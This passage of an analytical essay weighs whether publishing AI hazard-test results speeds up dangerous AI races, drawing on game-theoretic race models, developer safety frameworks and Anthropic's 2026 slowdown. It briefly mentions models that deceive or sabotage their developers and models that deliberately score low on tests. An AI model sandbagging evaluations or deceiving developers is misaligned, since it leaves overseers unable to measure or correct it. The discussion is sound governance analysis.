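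In the second, each team knows only its own capability *x*, and chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1. In the third, everything is public, and the risk is an average over all the gaps that might occur. For two teams, when *μ* is at least as large as *e*, the paper's formula for this average simplifies to

*e*/*μ* − *e*²/(3*μ*²)

The three situations give these chances of disaster:

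| Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The second row shows why knowledge can be harmful. Teams that know nothing expect to win half the time, so they avoid risks that could spoil a victory. A team that learns it is weak knows it will rarely win. It has little to lose from recklessness, so it cuts safety to improve its chances. A team that learns it is strong would like to be more careful, but it was already taking every precaution, so it can't offset the weak team's recklessness.

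Making capabilities public adds a different danger, because two strong teams may discover they are almost level. Races with very large gaps don't make up for these close ones, since safety can't go above 1. In the second row the average gap is two-thirds. If every race had that gap, the risk would be 33%, but because the gap varies, the risk is 42%.

The third row is an exception, because making everything public lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when teams already know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when enmity and *μ* are both low, although their abstract says simply that danger increases as teams know more. Their formulas imply that, at an enmity of 0.5, publication lowers the risk until *μ* reaches about 1.67 and raises it above that.

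This exception matters for hazard tests because AI companies have at least a rough idea of what their own AI models can do. Publishing a score moves them from the fourth column of the table towards the fifth, which can raise or lower the risk. In the race model, the clearest increase in risk comes from moving from the third column to the fourth, which a company does when it tests its own AI model, even if it keeps the result private. Few people would conclude that companies should stop testing, so the race model must leave out something important about why they test.

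### When the better team may lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They model two states building a dangerous military technology, with the same payoffs and the same trade-off between safety and performance. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

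1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

The parameter *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10.

Risk is usually higher in decisive races, because cutting corners is more likely to help a state win. When decisiveness (*m*) is low, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because it stops weak states from gambling. When *m* and enmity are both high, public knowledge can be more dangerous, because states that discover they are close in capability abandon their precautions. In the main example, with *μ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous when *m* is above about 6. At that threshold, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

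The difference may be small even in a very decisive race. The 2013 formulas assume that the better team always wins, and for the same values of *μ* and enmity they give a risk of about 49.5% whether capabilities are private or public. Emery-Xu and colleagues print a general condition for that case, under which publicity would do harm only at a higher *μ*, but it contains a cube where the 2013 formulas give a square.

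The Cold War illustrates both dangers. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A credible public count might have prevented some of this buildup. But Sputnik, the first satellite, was a credible public demonstration by a close rival, and it made President Eisenhower speed up an American programme that he had not treated as urgent.

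These cases show that both reactions are possible, but they don't test the model. The Americans were wrong about Soviet missiles, whereas states in the model may be uncertain but never hold false beliefs. If companies tend to overestimate their rivals, publishing accurate scores should do more good than the model implies.

Published measurements could also change how decisive a race seems. In 1939 and 1940, while physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining work with some accuracy, and they spent far more on it, though by then they were also at war. METR's time horizon chart may likewise make AI progress look predictable. If it persuades companies that extra effort reliably produces a lead, it raises their estimate of *m* and gives them more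 reason to cut corners, even if they learn nothing about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat *m* as fixed and known to everyone, so their model can't show how large this effect would be.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each state benefits less from its own safety work and so does less of it. When neither state knows its own or the other's capabilities and enmity is 1, both take half the precautions they would if only the winner could cause a disaster, unless they were already choosing complete safety. The revised assumption fits AI companies better than the original, because several of them run powerful models at the same time.

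### How far a hazard test fits these models

In both models, public information means that everyone knows exactly how capable everyone else is. A hazard test provides much less information. With margins of error as wide as those on METR's time horizons, two companies could compare their scores and still not know which was ahead. Their situation would be somewhere between private and public information.

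In these models, capability means the ability to win the race, which a hazard test may not measure. A rival can learn little about who will build the most powerful AI from a virology score, but a good deal from a score for automated research. The risk of close races in these models therefore applies mostly to tests of AI research.

Rivals also learn from each other's products. If those products already show that two companies are close, their situation is near the one in the table's fifth column whether or not anyone publishes a score. In the second row, moving from private to public knowledge adds about 8 percentage points of risk. Publishing scores would cause only part of that increase, unless secrecy or safeguards hid what the models could do.

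The models also treat the amount of shared information as fixed, but companies decide what to reveal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If so, companies in the closest races would be the least willing to publish their scores, and in the 2013 model, publication does the most harm in those races. A law requiring every company to publish would remove the protection that secrecy provides.

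### Learning that the technology is dangerous

A hazard test can show that an AI system is dangerous as well as capable. The 2013 model doesn't include this kind of discovery, because its teams know the chance of disaster from the start, and a disaster leaves them with nothing.

It is easy to add. Suppose a test convinces both teams that a disaster would cost each of them an amount *k*, so that its value is −*k* instead of 0. If the laggard overtakes, it lowers the winner's safety by Δ and raises the chance of paying that cost. The same reasoning as before gives the leader's safety as

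*s* = Δ(1 + *k*)/*e*

again with a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster was 80%. If *k* is 1, so that a disaster is as bad as victory is good, it falls to 60%. If *k* is 4, the leader takes every precaution. Emery-Xu and colleagues find an effect in the same direction whatever the states know about each other's capabilities: expected safety rises, or at least doesn't fall, as the average cost of a disaster goes up.

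A report that a rival is close behind can reduce safety, while a report that the technology could ruin its owner can increase it. Publishing the results of a hazard test often has both effects.

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that danger doesn't deter anyone from racing. In Tan's model, two players choose when to deploy an AI that might cause a global catastrophe. The catastrophe would harm the player that waits just as much as the player that deploys, so the harm cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race, and only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. Tan predicts that even a smaller disaster would fail as a warning.

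The models disagree over whether one company's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. In the extended 2013 model it does, because when a laggard overtakes the leader, a more reckless company wins instead of a safer one. In Tan's model it doesn't, because the rival will deploy anyway. The 2013 model better fits a company with a long lead, and Tan's better fits one of five evenly matched companies. Tan proposes making developers legally liable for the harm they cause, because costs that fall only on the company responsible don't cancel out when it decides whether to deploy.

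It therefore matters who would be harmed. A model that deceives or sabotages its own developer endangers that developer. A model that can help someone make a virus mostly endangers other people, unless the law makes its developer pay for the harm, and a developer may see more benefit than danger in a model that can automate AI research. This supports Shevlane and colleagues' proposal that developers share news of alignment problems more freely than details of dangerous capabilities.

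The effect of perceived danger may also depend on the size of the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. If both think losing control would do enough harm, both pause. If they are almost level and expect less harm, both race. Under some conditions in between, the leader pauses but the laggard keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. A frightening test result could therefore stop the most advanced developer without stopping the one behind it.

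### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once and can't react to what others do. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop that restriction and find that information about capabilities can be put to better use.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In one version, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 as it advances and shrink at a rate of 1 as its rival does, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Firms that start level with safety research can't keep to its pace if the effective hazard of racing is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or hold back together, depending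 on what each expects of the other. Above 1, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

A hazard test that raised both firms' estimate from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore make restraint possible, but each firm would still race if it expected the other to. Capability information would then help each firm check that its rival is holding back. If new models stay secret for six months before release, a firm that breaks the arrangement can gain the equivalent of three months' progress at top speed before anyone notices. The paper suggests that an outside evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking what companies have built internally.

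Faster news about rivals doesn't always make a race safer. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that can stop for good but not slow down. If a firm takes too long to find out that its rival has stopped, both may carry on until disaster. But when firms only partly trust each other, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

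### Less safety is not the same as an earlier arrival

The two models that compare private with public knowledge predict how careful the winner will be. They don't address the main question about publication, which is how much sooner it makes a dangerous capability arrive. The models contain no dates, and each team's underlying capability is the same whatever its rivals publish. We could treat a team's score as its speed, so that each unit of safety it gives up makes it one unit faster, but the models provide no way to convert those units into days or years.

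The models also leave out the money or new competitors that a published score attracts, which is the part of the signal effect that most obviously affects timing. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat budgets, and therefore the decision to enter the race, as fixed.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance that AGI then ends in catastrophe, depending on the size of the market. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are fewer firms, because each firm can spend more on both speed and safety. Dividing the same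 total resources among more firms increases both speed and the risk of catastrophe.

This suggests that when a published result impresses investors, its effect on risk depends on where they put their money. AGI should arrive sooner in either case, but it might be safer if they give more to a few existing companies and should be more dangerous if they split the money among new rivals. Even in the safer case, governments and outside researchers would have less time to prepare, which the model's conditional risk doesn't capture.

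*Racing to Ruin* connects danger to how far firms go. In one of its examples, firms take the technology no further than

(1/*κ*) log(*A*/*λ*₀)

where *A* is the proportional gain in profit from pressing on when the firms are level, *λ*₀ is the initial hazard, and *κ* is the rate at which the hazard grows. With *A* at 0.8, *κ* at 0.4 and *λ*₀ at 0.2, the limit is about 3.5 units of development time. If the firms learn that the hazard is twice as high, it falls to about 1.7. They would never build some of the systems they would otherwise have built. Fudenberg and Koh get this result by assuming that firms know the hazard and can see each other stop, which no published hazard test can guarantee.

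When a frightened company cuts safety, the time it gains depends on what it cuts. If it skips the final tests before a release, customers get the model sooner, but the capability already existed inside the company. Moving computing power from safety research to training would bring the capability itself forward. Suppose a company ends its safety research, which used a tenth of its computing power, and moves that share to building better models. The computing power for those models rises by 11%. If it was already doubling every year, the company would reach any given level about eight weeks sooner.

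## Whether measurements also slow developers down

A frightening test result could also make a company slow down. People who defend hazard tests argue that a public warning is worth some acceleration, which assumes that somebody acts on the warning. Developers have acted on such warnings several times since 2025, mostly by adding safeguards to a finished model or limiting who could use it. These steps do little about dangers that arise inside a company while it builds its next model.

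### Three results that brought safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). On May 22, 2025, the company applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. In one trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as others did with only the internet. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had passed the ASL-3 threshold, which concerns help for people with a basic technical background, but it could no longer rule this out. It added classifiers (programs that screen conversations for help with such weapons) and tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

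Anthropic released Opus 4 the same day, so the result caused no visible delay. The company had published its plans for these safeguards in advance, and the test mainly determined when it switched them on. Thresholds are supposed to work this way, since a company that prepares early has less need to wait. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers.

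OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. OpenAI treated it as its first product with "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month earlier, it had warned that its coming models would reach this level. OpenAI gave the agent extra training to refuse dangerous requests and added monitors that checked its output for biological threats. Work on these safeguards may have delayed the launch by some weeks, but OpenAI announced no delay to the product or to the research behind it.

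Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a delayed release. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses to offer to everyone, and gave it to selected organizations so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic said that its scaling policy had not required it to restrict the release. Development continued, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company had a model more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

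In all three cases the company was worried about what outsiders might do with its model. Holding back a release prevents most of that danger while the hold lasts, and in cybersecurity it also gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. Barnes worries about danger inside the company, which holding back a release does much less to reduce because the company can keep using the model to automate AI research.

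The three decisions also provide little support for publishing results. Anthropic and OpenAI acted on results they already had, and could have added the same safeguards without publishing any scores. Publication lets outsiders check whether a company has kept its promises, but only if those promises are firm enough to check.

### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies' safety frameworks often fall short of standards in other industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain the low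 scores. The scores measure only what companies have written down, and a company may be more careful in practice.

Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say, so a reader can't predict what the company will do when a model reaches a threshold. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

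Under several frameworks, developers also judge risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

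A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, one company's restraint prevents little harm and loses it customers. But if every company reasons this way, the risks add up. Suppose five companies each find that releasing a model without safeguards would add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, and each thinks this is small next to the risk from the other four. If all five release their models, they add a full percentage point. Stelling and colleagues warn that relative standards could weaken the whole industry's safeguards over time.

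Unfortunately, published hazard results could also help a company relax its safeguards under these clauses, which require evidence that a rival's model is dangerous and poorly guarded. One developer might add protections in response to a report that another uses as an excuse to remove them.

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its policy's central commitment, which was to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be confident of adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that version 3.0 of the policy replaced this commitment with more flexible responses. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

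*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, correctly points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But outsiders had reason to rely on the promise while it lasted. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a critic, asks how far the company broke its promises or benefited from people's reactions to them. The answer affects the reputation of safety frameworks in general, because people will trust a company's next promise to stop less if its last one lapsed when competition got harder.

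Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for more disclosure in return, through regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, which is how METR came to examine the company's reports. This moves some of the burden of acting from Anthropic to its readers, who have to make it stop or persuade it to if its own measurements no longer oblige it to.

Thresholds have changed as well. In March 2025, Anthropic's policy had a separate threshold for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. By July 2026, the threshold for automated research required either a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Better understanding of a risk can justify a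 change, and Anthropic publishes marked-up versions that let readers compare the wording. Stelling and colleagues found that some other changes came without a change log or a reason, which makes it hard to tell whether they reflect better understanding or weaker commitments.

### Anthropic reaches its threshold

The doubling threshold became a real test of the policy in November 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would have seen in two at the baseline pace. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

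On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) compared the versions of the prospectus in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the first, from October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already happened. It based the November 10 declaration on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, but it didn't name those models or give any dates or figures for them.

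The declaration matters to the whole world, but it first appeared in a document for prospective shareholders, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before, with a system card that said the model had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card's statement concerned a single model, while the declaration concerned the company's future pace.

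Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for the company to record critical AI development activity and to use AI to watch for security threats from people and AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether models are aligned. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the filing, it said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

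Twenty days later, Anthropic slowed part of its development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the steps and proposes legislation. In it, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would extend the delay if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company had also pushed back full internal use of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It had moved staff to security and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues it found in its systems.

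This pause goes further than any of the earlier cases because it delays building a model as well as selling it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay probably sets progress back by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and train a better model in January than they could have in November.

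Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, to keep each model from immediately speeding up work on the next. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. If each generation takes 120 days to build and work on it can't begin until the previous model can be used, a 14-day wait would slow progress by about a tenth, a 60-day wait by a third and a 90-day wait by a little over two-fifths. The real effect should be smaller, because people can keep working with older models during the wait.

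It's unclear whether any measurement caused these steps. Amodei said Anthropic delayed training because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security, not because of a safety incident. The announcement came less than four weeks after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Amodei had already called for a slower pace on September 12, when METR was about a month into its work at the company. Researchers, including some at Anthropic, were also warning publicly about self-improving AI at the time. Anthropic's internal data on acceleration may well have influenced him, in which case measurement had an effect that didn't depend on publication.

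Anthropic also behaved better than its stated commitments required. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October prospectus that the company would not pace its development alone, and that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI. A month later it had accepted a delay without waiting for its rivals. Investors didn't obviously punish it, since its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, which is much easier than delaying a model.

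### METR's findings in the campaign for a slowdown

People who want slower AI development quickly took up METR's estimate. Mowshowitz wrote that it had moved many people towards shorter timelines, and that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. He concluded that the companies could choose to stop or others could stop them. Chan and Huamani, reporting for the Associated Press, set the estimate beside Amodei's September essay, so readers could see that he was asking the industry to slow down while his own company was speeding up.

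An outside measurement is useful in this kind of argument because a company can't easily dismiss it as speculation, particularly when the company supplied the data. Journalists can also cite the number. Before METR published its measurement, critics had only Anthropic's own public figure from August, which was lower.

But the estimate alone doesn't show what anyone should do. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. The group thinks that very low risk would require many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. They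 disagree about how hard alignment is and whether China would cooperate, and a more precise estimate of Anthropic's pace wouldn't settle either question.

The estimate could also help Anthropic. If the company's business plan depends on AI improving AI, an independent finding that this is already happening is good news for its shareholders. METR published the estimate shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. As with other impressive results, the estimate's effect on the pace of AI depends on whether campaigners or investors have more influence over the company.

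Amodei's proposals would give such measurements more force. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators embedded in AI companies. He also wants legal limits on the speed of AI self-improvement and some control over the pace of frontier AI. He argues that responsible practices can also spread without a law, because when job candidates choose an employer for its safety record, its rivals take notice. But he concedes that this works best for a leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

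### How far tests lag behind models

Even a developer that always acts on a warning needs to get it in time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some outside testers' time with a model before its release had fallen from weeks to days. Several testers often have to share one connection with a cap on its use, so they can't run large evaluations. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed these limits on the testers' dependence on the companies' goodwill.

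Difficult tests are also expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would have to bid against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a simple model of how poor testing affects warnings. It assumes that all dangers lie on a single scale, so that an AI model has a true danger level *y*. Each test checks for one level of danger, and tests for levels above *y* detect nothing. The evaluators' estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

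The quality of the tests at each level is their sensitivity, *r*, which is the rate at which they detect an ability that the model has. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level *x* is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*

The estimate stays below *x* only if every test between *x* and the true level misses. If *r* is the same at every level, the formula becomes exp(−*r*(*y* − *x*)), and the estimate is below the true level by 1/*r* on average (ignoring the bottom of the scale).

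If *r* is 0.5 and models become more dangerous by one unit a month, the estimate is two months behind on average. Three months after a model crosses a threshold, there is still a 22% chance that the tests haven't shown it. If testers get less time and *r* falls to 0.25, the average lag grows to four months and that chance rises to 47%.

The lag gets much worse when models exceed the levels that tests cover. If *r* is 0.5 up to level 10 and nobody has written tests beyond it, the average estimate stays at 8 once a model passes level 10, however dangerous the model becomes. At level 16 the gap is 8 units, and it grows by a unit every month. Something like this has happened in AI research, where Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing money between tests close to the current estimate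 and tests for much more severe dangers, which limit how long a large jump can go unnoticed.

Faster progress has a mixed effect in this model. If good tests already exist at every level, a two-unit gap lasts only one month when AI models improve by two units a month. But evaluators have half as long to write the next tests. Publishing hazard results may therefore make later hazard tests go out of date sooner, if it speeds up development.

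Bova and colleagues' model shows how the problem works but not how large it is, because nobody knows *r* for real tests. They acknowledge that it would usually be hard to estimate. Their assumption that tests never overestimate capabilities is also too generous to published tests, because training can inflate the scores. An AI model that deliberately does badly would lower the estimate instead. They add that competition between developers can keep good tests from being built and can prevent people from acting on a good estimate once they have one.

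### When a warning is worth the speed-up

An invented example shows how much depends on whether people act. Suppose that publishing a result brings a dangerous threshold forward by two months but gives six months' warning, and that somebody makes good use of the warning with probability *p*. If a month of warning is worth as much as a month of delay, the expected benefit is 6*p* months and the cost is two. Publication is worthwhile if

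6*p* > 2, or *p* > 1/3

More generally, if the speed-up is *s* months, the warning lasts *w* months, and a month of used warning is worth *v* times as much as a month of delay, then *p* must be greater than *s*/(*vw*). Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumption | Publication is worthwhile if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Two months' speed-up, six months' warning | 33% |
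| The tests lag by two months, leaving four months' warning | 50% |
| A month of warning is worth half a month of delay | 67% |
| People would have used a private warning 30% of the time anyway | 63% |
| The speed-up is one week | 4% |

If the tests lag by two months and each month of warning is worth only half a month of delay, publication would at best break even, and only if people were certain to use the warning. If the speed-up is a week, almost any chance of a useful response makes publication worthwhile. The fourth row matters because the companies' own tests led to the safeguards on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, so only the extra chance of action from publication should count in its favour.

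The sum leaves out who acts and what they do. A speed-up may affect every developer even if a warning changes the behaviour of only one. Six months spent on better classifiers could prevent a biological attack without doing anything about a model that automates AI research. If Christiano is right, later months are worth more to safety researchers than earlier ones. Some people may also use the warning to start a weapons programme.

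The calculation also treats *p* and the speed-up as independent, though both probably depend on how alarming the result is. Suppose a mild result has a 30% chance of prompting a useful response and speeds things up by two months. A more alarming result doubles the chance to 60%, but it also excites investors, which doubles the speed-up to four months. The probability needed to justify publishing then rises from 33% to 67%, so neither result is worth publishing.
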